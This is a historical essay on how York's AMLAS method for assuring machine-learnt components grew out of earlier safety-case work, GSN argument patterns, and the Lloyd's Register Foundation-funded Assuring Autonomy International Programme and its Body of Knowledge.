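# Origins of AMLAS in the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme

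## Safety cases and argument patterns at York before machine learning

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learnt component, such as the object detector in a self-driving car. Six researchers at the University of York released the first version in February 2021. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process that engineers follow while developing the component and a set of safety case patterns that they use to turn the results into an argument.

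AMLAS came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university funded. Its argument patterns build on earlier work at York, where computer scientists had worked on safety arguments since the early 1990s, mostly for systems with hand-written software. AMLAS uses their notation and their way of reusing arguments.

### Safety cases and the Goal Structuring Notation

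A safety case uses evidence and an organised argument to explain why a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. York authors usually take their definition from the British Defence Standard 00-56, and the AMLAS guidance repeats the standard's wording almost unchanged. The definition includes the use and the environment because safety depends on them. An argument that an insulin pump is safe for patients at home, for example, may fail for the same pump on a hospital ward. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses the wider term "assurance case" for any evidenced argument that a system, service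 or organisation will operate as intended, which includes security cases.

A stack of test reports doesn't show which danger each test addressed or whether the tests together are enough, so the evidence needs an argument to explain it. In the early 1990s engineers wrote these arguments in prose, and the results were often unclear and badly structured, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a history that the University of York submitted to a national assessment of research. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid wrote in *Safety Case Development* (1995) that safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive because systems were more integrated and certification standards were stricter.

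Researchers at York first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of argument to industrial safety cases, but their industrial partners wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a requirements engineering technique that breaks a high-level goal into lower ones. This produced the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation for claims, the strategies that link them, their context and the evidence. Companies including Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register tried it out.

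A small argument, put together from illustrations that Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns* (1998), drew for a control system, has these parts:

- **Claim:** the control system is safe.
- **Context:** the list of hazards that engineers found in a functional hazard analysis. Here it has two entries, H1 and H2.
- **Strategy:** argue over each hazard on the list.
- **Sub-claim 1:** the designers have eliminated H1. The evidence is a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof about the software.
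- **Sub-claim 2:** the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year. The evidence is a fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could lead to the hazard.

In the drawing, claims ("goals" in GSN) are in rectangles, the strategy is in a parallelogram and each item of evidence (a "solution") is in a circle. One type of arrow means "supported by" and the other means "in the context of". A reviewer can start at the top and check the step at each arrow. In this example, the reviewer can easily see that if the analysts overlooked a third hazard, the top claim could be false even though both sub-claims are true.

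GSN spread widely. According to the university's history, Adelard, one supplier of safety case software, had licensed its tool to 3,000 users by 2013 and estimated that 75% of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. York wrote that history to demonstrate its own impact, and the figures are evidence that GSN was used, not that it made aircraft safer. A clear GSN diagram can still present a bad argument, and York's researchers spent much of the next fifteen years on that problem.

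### Reusing arguments: patterns and their blanks

In *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997), Kelly and McDermid observed that projects were already reusing safety arguments informally, and proposed documenting the common structures as "safety case patterns". Their 1998 paper described how people cut and pasted passages from one project's safety case into the next.

Reusing an earlier safety argument saved work but was dangerous. The new system might differ from the old one in a way that undermined an unwritten assumption. If the original argument was faulty, no one could tell which later safety cases had copied the fault. Kelly and McDermid also raised more ordinary problems, such as missed opportunities for reuse and the loss of expertise recorded only in old documents.

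They borrowed the remedy from the architect Christopher Alexander, who had tried to describe what makes a courtyard or a street pleasant to use, and from software designers who had adapted his idea to code. An argument pattern is a reusable argument structure with blanks, which are marked in the text by curly brackets. One symbol on a GSN element shows that its blanks are still open, and another shows that a claim still lacks support. Instantiating the pattern means filling the blanks with the facts and evidence of one system.

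One of their examples begins with the claim "{System X} is Safe". The strategy is to argue over every safety-related function of the system, and the context lists those functions. The claim "{Function Y} is safe" sits below the strategy, and a mark on the arrow means that engineers repeat this claim for each function on the list. Safe functions can still interfere with one another, so the pattern also requires one of two further claims, that the functions are independent or that their interactions are not hazardous.

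The second demand shows where careless reuse would do harm. Suppose one project's functions are independent because each runs on its own hardware. An engineer on the next project, where two functions share a processor, copies the branch containing the independence claim along with the rest of the argument. Every blank is filled and the diagram looks finished, but the claim is false for the new project.

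For this reason Kelly and McDermid wanted each pattern to have a written description as well as a diagram, covering its purpose, the information it requires, its known pitfalls and the situations where engineers should not use it. They attached a specimen for the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), complete except for its "Examples" section, which is marked "TBD". The pattern sorts hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. For a tolerable hazard, engineers must argue that it comes with some benefit, that they have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate. Kelly and McDermid warn that the three classes must together cover every level of risk, or the argument will leave out some hazards.

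Kelly and McDermid wanted to capture elements and themes of an argument, and said they were not aiming for whole reusable safety cases. Later York work was more ambitious. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2011), Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues tried a connected set of patterns for software on two real-world case studies. AMLAS has a set of patterns meant to produce the complete safety case for a learnt component.

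### Separating safety from confidence

In 2011 two York researchers and two from the University of Virginia addressed a different fault in safety cases. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues observed in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that safety case writers were mixing two kinds of argument in one structure. For example, a safety case might claim that a component tolerates its operating forces and cite a stress test as evidence. A reader may accept that the test is relevant to the claim but still wonder whether the testers followed the procedure, tested the right version, or corrupted the results before analysing them. Those doubts concern the evidence rather than the hazard. Writers who answered them inside the main argument ended up including anything that might bear on safety. The arguments rambled, necessary steps got lost in the volume, and reviewers could no longer see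 the weak points.

The proposal was to write two separate arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts that lie on the causal chain to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument's context, evidence and reasoning.

An assurance claim point (ACP) joins the two. It is a small black rectangle, with a name, on one of the links in the GSN diagram, and it marks a place where the author has asserted something and owes the reader a reason. There are three kinds of link to mark:

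| Link with the claim point | What the author asserts | The case of the two-hazard control system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim to strategy or sub-claims | The sub-claims, if true, are enough to support the claim | Dealing with H1 and H2 makes the system safe |
| Claim or strategy to context | The context is appropriate and trustworthy | The hazard list is right for this system |
| Claim to evidence | The evidence is appropriate and trustworthy | The fault tree analysis supports the figure for H2 |

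The confidence argument at each claim point has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for the assertion, that engineers have identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. To justify tolerating one, engineers can argue that evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety case barely depends on the assertion, or both.

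The paper's worked example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument covers five hazards, including too much insulin, too little insulin and electric shock, and takes the pump's design document as context. One claim point is attached to the link to that document. The paper gives three reasons the document might mislead: the word processor might have corrupted it, somebody might have cited the wrong version, or a patient might have altered the pump since. It treats the risk of corruption as tolerable because nobody has reported such a fault and because tests on the finished pump would expose an error in the document. For an altered pump, it relies on the absence of reports of tampering and on the pump's own consistency checks.

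The example also shows how much work this could take, since every safety argument rests on a great many documents. The authors concede that engineers could generate confidence evidence for ever, and that defending every assertion in a large safety argument may be impractical. They advise matching the effort to the risk and starting with the assertions associated with the most risk reduction. They report "preliminary experience" of clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, but give no measurements. The engineers who maintain the GSN standard added claim points in version 3, in May 2021. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* later extended claim points to attach arguments about a system's operation to the argument about its design.

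The 2011 paper's section on "the difficulties with a single argument" criticizes mixing safety and confidence in one argument. It does not object to a single safety argument for a whole system, and the paper's insulin pump example has one. The paper is a source for the confidence arguments that York used later, but it gives no direct reason for AMLAS's division of the safety argument by stages of development.

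### Keeping the intent of a requirement

A closer precedent for the stages lies in York's work on software. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, held that the many competing software standards shared a small core, which they wrote down as four principles and one more that cuts across them:

- **Principle 1:** engineers define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.
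- **Principle 2:** they maintain the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
- **Principle 3:** they show that the software satisfies the requirements.
- **Principle 4:** they identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- **Principle 4+1:** their confidence in all this is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, illustrates the second principle, which is the least obvious, with an accident on 14 September 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw. In its account, the aircraft had a sound high-level requirement that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow it down after landing, must not deploy in the air. The designers had to define "on the ground" in terms that a computer could check. In simplified form, the spoilers could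 deploy only if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met.

The crew had banked the aircraft to the right because they expected a cross-wind, but they met a tail-wind instead. The aircraft touched down with weight on one side only, and the wheel on that side slid over the flooded runway without turning at the required speed. The software prevented braking, as specified, because its conditions had not been met, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

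The system met every detailed requirement and would have passed a test against them. The error was in translating "on the ground" into "weight on both gears or fast wheels", which is not equivalent in all weathers. Hawkins and colleagues argue that putting every detail into the first requirement would avoid the problem in theory but is impossible in practice, because many details depend on later design decisions. Someone therefore has to check the intent again at each step. Hawkins and colleagues also found that existing standards were good at requiring traceability, the record of which low-level requirement came from which high-level one, but weaker at requiring the rationale behind the link.

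Their argument pattern builds this check into its structure. It starts with one claim for each way the software could contribute to a hazard. For the hazard "incorrect altitude displayed", the software could pass on a wrong value or fail to pass on any value. The argument then moves down through "tiers", or levels of design, for example from requirements to high-level design and from detailed design to code. At each tier, engineers repeat the argument that the requirements preserve the intent of the tier above and that the design decisions have introduced no new hazardous behaviour. They can add test or analysis evidence at any tier.

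Principle 4 includes the check for new hazards, which covers cases where nobody misread a requirement. For example, in 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave false warnings and its autopilot behaved dangerously. A sensor had failed four years earlier and the software had rightly ignored it, but a restart cleared the record of the fault. When the back-up sensor also failed, the software started using the broken one again.

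Principle 4+1 incorporates the confidence argument of 2011 and limits how extensive that argument must be for a given system. For example, at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Because the two are independent, the software contributes less to the risk and its developers need less evidence.

This tiered argument resembles AMLAS more than anything else York published before machine learning, because it reflects the conclusion that a software safety case has to cover development from requirements to verification. The resemblance is an inference from the documents.

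Some of the same researchers also asked whether a safety argument was worth having where a standard already prescribes what developers must do. In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid worked through the software of an aircraft wheel braking system twice, once with an assurance case and once with prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Even a developer who follows a prescriptive standard benefits from an explicit argument, because it explains how the evidence supports the claim of safety.

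In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) still counted confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact and treating safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice, and expected the largest gains to come from a better process for developing safety cases rather than from new notations or tools.

### Software without a written design

The tiers of the 2013 pattern depend on a written design. An engineer can trace a line of code to the detailed requirement it implements, and then trace that requirement up to a hazard. Most of this chain is missing for a learnt model.

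In supervised learning, the kind that AMLAS mainly addresses, developers collect a training set of *n* examples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). For a system that recognises road signs, each *x* is an image and each *y* is the correct label. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* produced the labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and they look for a function *h* that approximates *f*. They adjust the model's parameters to reduce a "loss", a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. A single high-definition video frame contains more than six million pixel values, and no one can write out the rule that leads from those values to "stop sign". People use machine learning for such tasks for this reason, and the data set takes the place of the detailed specification.

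York's first principle still applies fairly well after this change. Engineers can still work out how a missed stop sign would endanger the car and set a requirement against it. The second principle is harder to satisfy. There is no detailed design to inspect between "recognise stop signs" and the model's parameters, so engineers have to convey the requirement's intent through the choice of images, the labels and the loss. A training set with hardly any signs in snow would repeat the mistake of Warsaw, because the model could match every example and still not do what its designers meant. Hazardous behaviour is also harder to anticipate without a design to analyse. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, so that the car obeys a sign meant for traffic leaving the motorway and brakes hard on the main carriageway.

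They even write that the established safety methods for conventional software "are not applicable" to machine-learnt components. That seems too strong, and it comes from researchers presenting a replacement. AMLAS keeps the safety case, GSN and instantiable patterns. The sequence of tiers did not carry over, because collecting data and training a model have no counterpart in conventional software development.

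Researchers at York were working on the safety of neural networks well over a decade before the argument patterns for learnt models that led towards AMLAS. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library* lists a 2003 paper by Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly on safety criteria for artificial neural networks.

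## The Lloyd's Register Foundation and the funding of the York programme, 2016 to 2018

The AAIP got most of its money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that dates from 2012. The Foundation owns Lloyd's Register, a company in business since 1760 that independently checks the safety of equipment for shipping, energy and transport firms. The charity's purposes are to secure high technical standards that protect life and property at sea, on land and in the air, and to advance public education.

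According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018), the charity is funded by the company's profits and the charity's own investments. In the year to June 2018, the company contributed only £60,000 and the investments £10.2 million. The chief executive, Richard Clegg, wrote that the Foundation preferred to concentrate its grants, and that the larger ones could be £10–15 million over five to ten years. The York grant was at the lower end of both ranges.

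### The 2016 review

By 2016 governments were already spending heavily on robots. The European Union was investing €700 million, and Britain had put more than £200 million into doctoral training, equipment and driverless vehicles since 2014. The Foundation commissioned a report to find "white spaces", its term for areas where a charity concerned with safety could still make a difference.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* appeared in October 2016. Its five principal authors, mostly roboticists, were David Lane of Heriot-Watt University, David Bisset, Rob Buckingham, Geoff Pegman and Tony Prescott. They held a two-day workshop in London in March 2016 with 14 outside experts, including a lawyer, a sociologist, an ethicist and a manager from Dyson. Nine people from the Foundation and Lloyd's Register also took part, and anyone could comment online.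 The lists of authors, panel members and respondents include nobody from the later York team.

Much of the review is about inspection, which is Lloyd's Register's own business. Before a person can inspect a pressure vessel at an oil or gas plant, the operators must disconnect it and vent it until the vapour level is safe. A robot could inspect it faster and more thoroughly. The safety of the vessel would then depend on the robot, and Lane and colleagues warned that a robot without proper assurance of its own would become the "limiting assurance factor" for the whole installation.

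They thought this assurance would be hardest to get outside the factory. Engineers can put a welding robot behind a barrier and test it in the only setting where it will work. For a robot among the public, engineers can't list every critical situation in advance, and they may not be able to reproduce the known ones often enough for testing.

The review ends with nine priority areas:

| Priority area | What the review proposed |
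| --- | --- |
| Open data standards | A body to develop common standards across industries |
| Open data sets | Large collections of inspection data with confirmed failures, held by an "honest broker" |
| Shared knowledge for robots | An open platform where robots can look up maintenance data and procedures |
| Self-certification of equipment | A small trial, and talks about the effect on regulators |
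| Assurance of learning systems | A more detailed investigation |
| Cybersecurity | Joint work by security and robotics researchers, perhaps with a public hacking challenge |
| Software integrity | Cheaper ways to meet existing standards for critical software |
| Ethics and public trust | International standards, for example for "no-win" decisions |
| Skills | Support for teachers, and placements for researchers in the assurance industry |

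Lane and colleagues explained that most of these recommendations concerned assurance because that was where they saw a gap in funding. Other funders were already paying for sensing, planning and control. The finding was convenient for a charity that owns an assurance company, and some of that company's managers had helped to reach it. Still, the argument about existing funding is reasonable in itself.

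The one-paragraph recommendation on learning systems matters most for AMLAS. It starts from the usual approach to certification, in which engineers specify what a system should do and then test it against that specification. A component that keeps learning in service may learn something that makes the system unsafe after it has passed the tests. One remedy is to let the component learn only before testing, but the robot then loses some of its ability to adapt, and the tests still don't cover situations that nobody foresaw.

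AMLAS addresses a difficulty that this paragraph largely leaves out. Even when a model has stopped learning and will behave as it did in the tests, it has no written design to trace back to a hazard. The review gave York's researchers a reason to work on learning systems, but they had to identify this problem themselves.

Lane and colleagues also expected assurance processes for learning systems to emerge in five to ten years, or between late 2021 and 2026. York released AMLAS a few months before that period began.

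### From the announcement to the launch

The University of York (2017) announced the programme on 9 November 2017. John McDermid, who had written the early papers on safety case patterns with Tim Kelly, was to lead it. The announcement said the 2016 review had identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots. This is slightly stronger than the review's wording, which gives more space to assurance than to regulation and also discusses investment risk, skills and public trust at length.

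Kelly called the programme "a response to the review" in a set of slides from September 2018, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

It is less clear why the Foundation chose York. The announcement mentions York's 30 years of research and training in the field, but no competition. Lloyd's Register had been one of the companies that tried out York's Goal Structuring Notation in its early days, so it already knew York's work. The Foundation also tended to start projects itself, and it classed 95% of its new awards in 2017/18 as ones it had led and 5% as responses to unsolicited proposals. Both facts suggest, but do not prove, that the Foundation sought York out.

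The contract ran for five years from January 2018. The programme officially launched at the university on 5 July 2018, with speakers from the Foundation, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (a British public funder of research) and Ocado Technology, according to the University of York's *Launch of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (2018).

### Ten million or twelve

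Sources give the programme's funding as either £10 million or £12 million. The Foundation pledged £10 million and the university £2 million. York usually gives the total, as it did in the 2017 announcement and in its retrospective, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The Foundation tends to give £10 million, which matches its own share, as in *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely*.

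Kelly's slides list York's contribution as "circa £2M" for management and leadership. If that is accurate, the Foundation's grant paid for almost all of the research.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's web page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* gives a third figure, £13.9 million. This is the value of a grant running from 2017 to 2028, so it also covers the centre that succeeded the programme in January 2024. The page also describes that centre as a "£10mil partnership" and dates the 2016 review to 2018, so it is not the best source for the early history.

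The programme also ran longer than its 2018 contract provided for. The five-year term from January 2018 would have run to the end of 2022, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme publish 'A Year in Review'* describes 2022 as the penultimate year, and York gives the dates as 2018 to 2023. York reports that the programme produced 169 peer-reviewed papers over the six years and trained more than 1,000 people.

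### The work planned in 2018

Kelly divided the programme into four strands. One was work on assurance and regulation in support of "demonstrators", projects that used real prototypes or systems already in service. Another was more fundamental research, including the assurance of deep learning and "dynamic" safety cases. The other two were education and training for professionals, and support for the international community. All four were to contribute to or draw on an online Body of Knowledge.

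The slides also list 14 "critical barriers to assurance", without definitions. They fall roughly into four groups:

- **The system's behaviour:** adaptation, bounding behaviour, monitoring, and systems of systems.
- **People:** explanations, handover, and human-robot interaction.
- **Evidence:** the role of simulation, training and testing AI, validation, and verification.
- **Approval and use:** cross-domain usage, incident and accident investigation, and risk acceptance.

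The 2016 review helps explain some of these. For example, Lane and colleagues illustrated the handover problem with a self-driving car that enters fog and can no longer interpret the road. A person who hasn't been driving for some time probably won't react quickly or correctly enough to take over. They concluded that it may sometimes be safer for the machine to keep making decisions, even imperfect ones, and that designers should concentrate on "failing well".

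Of the 14 barriers in the slides, "Training and testing AI" is the closest to AMLAS. It includes training alongside testing as a matter for assurance. This was an addition for a team that had spent years on hand-written software, because it made the way developers produce a model part of the safety problem. The slides don't give this barrier priority over the others.

Kelly's list of safety challenges also separates the question of how engineers can see enough of what a system has already learnt to assure its safety from the question of how they should reason about learning while the system is in operation. The 2016 review had mostly combined the two questions. AMLAS mostly addresses the first.

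AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning, which was not obviously the plan in 2018. Under core research, Kelly listed the Body of Knowledge, "dynamic assurance" for systems that learn in operation, and the assurance of deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The intention was to extend the reinforcement learning results to other techniques. The slides don't show whether the team changed its starting point over the next two years or the work on supervised models developed alongside the planned research.

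Kelly wrote that many of the technical problems had no known solution, and that the programme had neither the resources nor the expertise to solve them alone.

### The demonstrator projects

The Foundation's money was never meant to stay entirely in York. Kelly recorded an intention that other organisations would carry out "significant parts" of the programme, and the demonstrators were the main way of doing this. Four projects gave presentations at the July launch. By September the programme had agreed on five and was finalising the contracts:

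| Project | Who led it, or where it took place |
| --- | --- |
| Assistive robots in healthcare | Bristol Robotics |
| Construction machines that work together | Volvo Construction Equipment, Sweden |
| Robots working with people in flexible manufacturing | Machining Centres Europe, Italy |
| Autonomous management of medication | The intensive care unit of a hospital in Derby |
| Autonomous road vehicles | Adelard, with vehicles in Japan |

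Adelard was the company whose software had helped to spread GSN. The Foundation later described two of the projects in more detail. In Volvo's project, the researchers adapted hazard analysis methods for a partly automated quarry. The healthcare team built a prototype ceiling-mounted robot to help frail older people, and consulted carers, regulators and likely users about what it should do.

At the launch McDermid opened a second call for proposals. It offered between £100,000 and £500,000 each for up to ten more projects, with a deadline of 9 September, according to the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018). York was also studying the safety of a combine harvester and tractor with Harper Adams University, and hoped to turn the study into a full demonstrator.

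The final number of demonstrators was 26. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts their total value at over £5.5 million, an average of about £210,000 each. It is not clear whether this total includes money from the partners. If it all came from the programme, the demonstrators used nearly half of the original £12 million, and the rest had to cover York's own machine learning research, training, the Body of Knowledge and management.

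### The 2018 team

Kelly's slides name 18 people. Six of them later wrote AMLAS: Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli. The other twelve were John McDermid, Tim Kelly, Mark Nicholson, Rob Alexander, Ana MacIntosh, Sarah Heathwood, Chrysle Hudson, Helen Monkhouse, Saud Yonbawi, Sean White, John Bragg and Ioannis Stefanakos.

Everyone who later wrote AMLAS was already on the team in the programme's first year. Hawkins and Habli had written the 2013 principles of software safety with Kelly. Calinescu and Paterson soon took up machine learning and wrote a survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), with Rob Ashmore of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government agency. Calinescu and Paterson both gave the AAIP as an affiliation.

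The two groups then published together. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, published by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues in 2020, lists five of the six later AMLAS authors, all but Jia, as AAIP members. All six gave that affiliation when Hawkins and colleagues released AMLAS the following year.

### What the grant explains

In its article on the "new autonomous world", the Lloyd's Register Foundation wrote that its grant "helped develop" AMLAS, and Hawkins credited the Foundation's funding with enabling the team to create the Body of Knowledge. These statements are the strongest evidence linking the funding to AMLAS. The article overstates what AMLAS does when it presents the method as showing that machine-learning components can perform their tasks safely. AMLAS can help engineers argue that a particular component is safe, but the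 argument may still fail.

The grant is probably also why specialists in safety arguments and in machine learning worked on one team for several years. Their shared affiliation is documented, but the slides don't show whose salary the grant paid, and established academics such as McDermid and Kelly were at York long before it. York researchers had also published on the safety of neural networks in 2003, so they might well have returned to the subject without the Foundation, though probably on a smaller scale.

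AMLAS is also broad in scope, like the Foundation's own work. The Foundation lists twelve sectors that it serves, including aerospace, food and rail, and the first five demonstrators ranged from hospitals to building sites. The opening of the AMLAS guidance mentions healthcare, cars and manufacturing. A car manufacturer funding the same research would probably have wanted something closer to its own industry's standards. The Foundation's influence on the scope of AMLAS is an inference, since the guidance could have been just as general for purely academic reasons.

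The link between the funding and free publication has somewhat better support. Public education is one of the Foundation's charitable purposes, and the Foundation described the Body of Knowledge as a freely accessible resource for anyone who develops or regulates autonomous systems. A team producing such a resource had good reason to write practical guidance as well as research papers. But the 2017 and 2018 announcements don't mention any requirement that York publish a particular method, for machine learning or anything else, free of charge.

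The early documents also do not show that the Foundation asked for something like AMLAS. Clegg's account of the year's notable grants in the 2017/18 annual review does not mention the York programme. Kelly's slides of September 2018 are the earliest of the programme's documents to mention anything close to AMLAS. Besides the barrier on training and testing, they describe a European training network in which York was a partner, with research institutes in Kaiserslautern, Toulouse and Leuven. One of the network's posts for young researchers was titled "Assurance Case Arguments for Machine Learning". This was a research topic, and a named method with a process came later. The slides contain no plan to confine the argument to one component or to divide it into stages.

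## The body of knowledge and its entry on machine learning, 2018 to 2019

The Body of Knowledge (BoK) is an online collection of assurance objectives for robots and autonomous systems, with guidance on how to meet them. Entry 2.3 covers system components built with machine learning. AMLAS cites this entry and its three sub-entries.

The collection's index page, the University of York's *Body of Knowledge*, still links to three early documents: John McDermid's introduction from June 2018, Richard Hawkins's description of the scope and structure from April 2019, and an outline of the full structure from July 2019.

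### From a framework to a body of knowledge

The programme had planned a "framework". In his introduction, McDermid instead proposed a body of knowledge made up of problems, principles and practices, and stated that this body of knowledge was not itself a safety case. It had to be useful for both quarry machines and hospital robots, so developers who used it would still have to write their own arguments.

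A collection of separate entries suited a programme that depended on other organisations. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018) gives shipping as an example of an industry that needs a global solution because its robots must work internationally. With separate entries, a shipping specialist could add guidance on one subject without rewriting the rest. But a collection doesn't tell developers what order to do the work in, or how to combine the results into an argument.

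Contributors from different industries also needed a common vocabulary. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge definitions* set default meanings, which guidance for a particular industry could override. Two of the definitions matter for machine learning. Verification means checking that something complies with its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is correct, so a model can pass verification against an incorrect specification.

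### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

The BoK divides what an autonomous system does into four functions: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, or "SUDA". Suppose a hospital uses a robot trolley to carry linen:

- **Sensing:** a camera takes pictures of the corridor.
- **Understanding:** software recognises a patient in the pictures and estimates how far away the patient is.
- **Deciding:** the software chooses to stop.
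- **Acting:** the brakes stop the trolley.

The division helps engineers find the source of a danger. If the trolley hits a patient, the camera may have been dirty, the software may have mistaken the patient for a curtain, the planner may have set a route too close to the patient, or the brakes may have worn out. Each fault needs different evidence and a different remedy.

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* states that developers could use machine learning for any of the four functions, but in practice were most likely to use it for understanding and deciding. A diagram in *Assuring Autonomy*, slides by McDermid (2020), also places learnt software in those two functions, alongside traditional software, so one system can contain both. For example, the trolley might use a neural network to recognise people and a hand-written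 rule to decide when to stop.

The line between understanding and deciding is not sharp. The BoK defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control, and its examples of such decisions include stopping at a red light and classifying an object as a person instead of a lamp-post. Under SUDA, classifying the object would normally count as understanding. This matters little for the trolley, but some learnt systems turn camera images directly into steering commands, and engineers can't easily divide the evidence for such systems between understanding and deciding.

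### The structure of April 2019

Hawkins's document divided the BoK into four main areas, which the online version keeps:

| Area | Examples of subjects |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Defining required behaviour | Hazards, the operating environment, operating scenarios, people's interactions with the machine, security |
| 2. Implementing the system so that it behaves as required | Requirements for sensing and understanding, machine learning, simulation, explainability, change during operation |
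| 3. Understanding and controlling deviations from that behaviour | Ways in which each part may deviate, and how to mitigate them |
| 4. Gaining approval for operation | Finding the rules that apply and understanding what they require |

Each entry in the 2019 structure had an objective, a description of its context and a list of approaches for demonstrating that a developer had met the objective. Many entries still had their approaches marked "TBD" (to be determined). The online version replaces the approaches with "practical guidance".

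The finished parts were therefore mostly a list of things to demonstrate. Such a list is useful because an engineer who works through it may find a subject the project has forgotten, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

The first area is the basis for the others. McDermid explained its importance with the "operational design domain" (ODD), the set of conditions in which designers intend a vehicle to operate. Unrestricted public roads are too varied for anyone to assure a vehicle's safety in every situation, so designers limit the conditions. They then have to show that the vehicle is safe within those limits, detects when it is leaving them, and behaves safely when it does. In a diagram, McDermid noted that these claims are not independent. For example, fog may blind the camera that the vehicle needs to recognise fog.

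### Entry 2.3 and its three parts

The objective of entry 2.3 is a machine learning implementation that meets the defined safety requirements. The entry mentions neural networks, Bayesian networks (models that represent how probabilities depend on one another) and reinforcement learning. Under the entry, developers should consider how their choice of technology affects assurance. Its scope is broader than that of AMLAS, which focuses on supervised learning.

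The entry has three sub-objectives, for the training data, the learning process and the verification of the result.

**Training data (2.3.1).** Developers have to show that the training data adequately represent the system's operating environment and scenarios. According to the University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, the data must cover every operating scenario in the defined environment. Developers must also avoid overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. For example, a hospital trolley trained in one corridor with green walls might learn to recognise people only against green, and fail to detect them after the walls are repainted.

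This sub-objective connects the data to the first area of the BoK. The trolley's developers can't judge whether their pictures are representative until someone has written down where the trolley will go and which people it will encounter. If the list of scenarios leaves out patients in wheelchairs, the data can match the list perfectly and still be inadequate.

The learning approach has to suit the safety requirements. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process* covers the developers' choice of model types and parameters, whether the system learns only before it enters service ("off-line") or also afterwards ("on-line"), and the uncertainty in a model's output. McDermid's slides give the example of a model that is "80% sure" that an object is a vehicle. The part of the system that decides what to do next has to handle the other 20%, and the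 uncertainty carries over into its decision.

The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* requires developers to demonstrate that the finished model satisfies the safety requirements. It allows both testing and static analysis, which examines the model without running it. The evidence has to cover all the defined scenarios and give confidence in the model throughout its operation. Developers must also keep the test data separate from the training data, because otherwise a model that has memorised its training examples would seem to perform better than it does.

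These three sub-objectives correspond in order to the three middle stages of AMLAS: data management, model learning and model verification. The resemblance is only moderate evidence that AMLAS got its stages from the BoK. According to Entry 2.3, its parts reflect the main elements of a machine learning process, and anyone dividing up that process would probably arrive at something similar.

The entry has no sub-objective for deployment, the fourth stage in the lifecycle that McDermid showed in January 2020. The BoK covers much of deployment elsewhere, in general entries on monitoring and on handling change during operation. Those entries apply to the whole system, whether or not it contains machine-learnt components.

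### Failures of learnt components

The third area has two entries on learnt components that go wrong in service despite efforts to prevent it. One, *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations*, requires developers to look for mechanisms that could make the component deviate during operation. Its examples are mechanisms that cause false positives, such as a trolley stopping for a shadow, and false negatives, such as a trolley not stopping for a patient. According to the entry, these mechanisms are often harder to find than in traditional systems because it is difficult to explain what a learnt model is doing.

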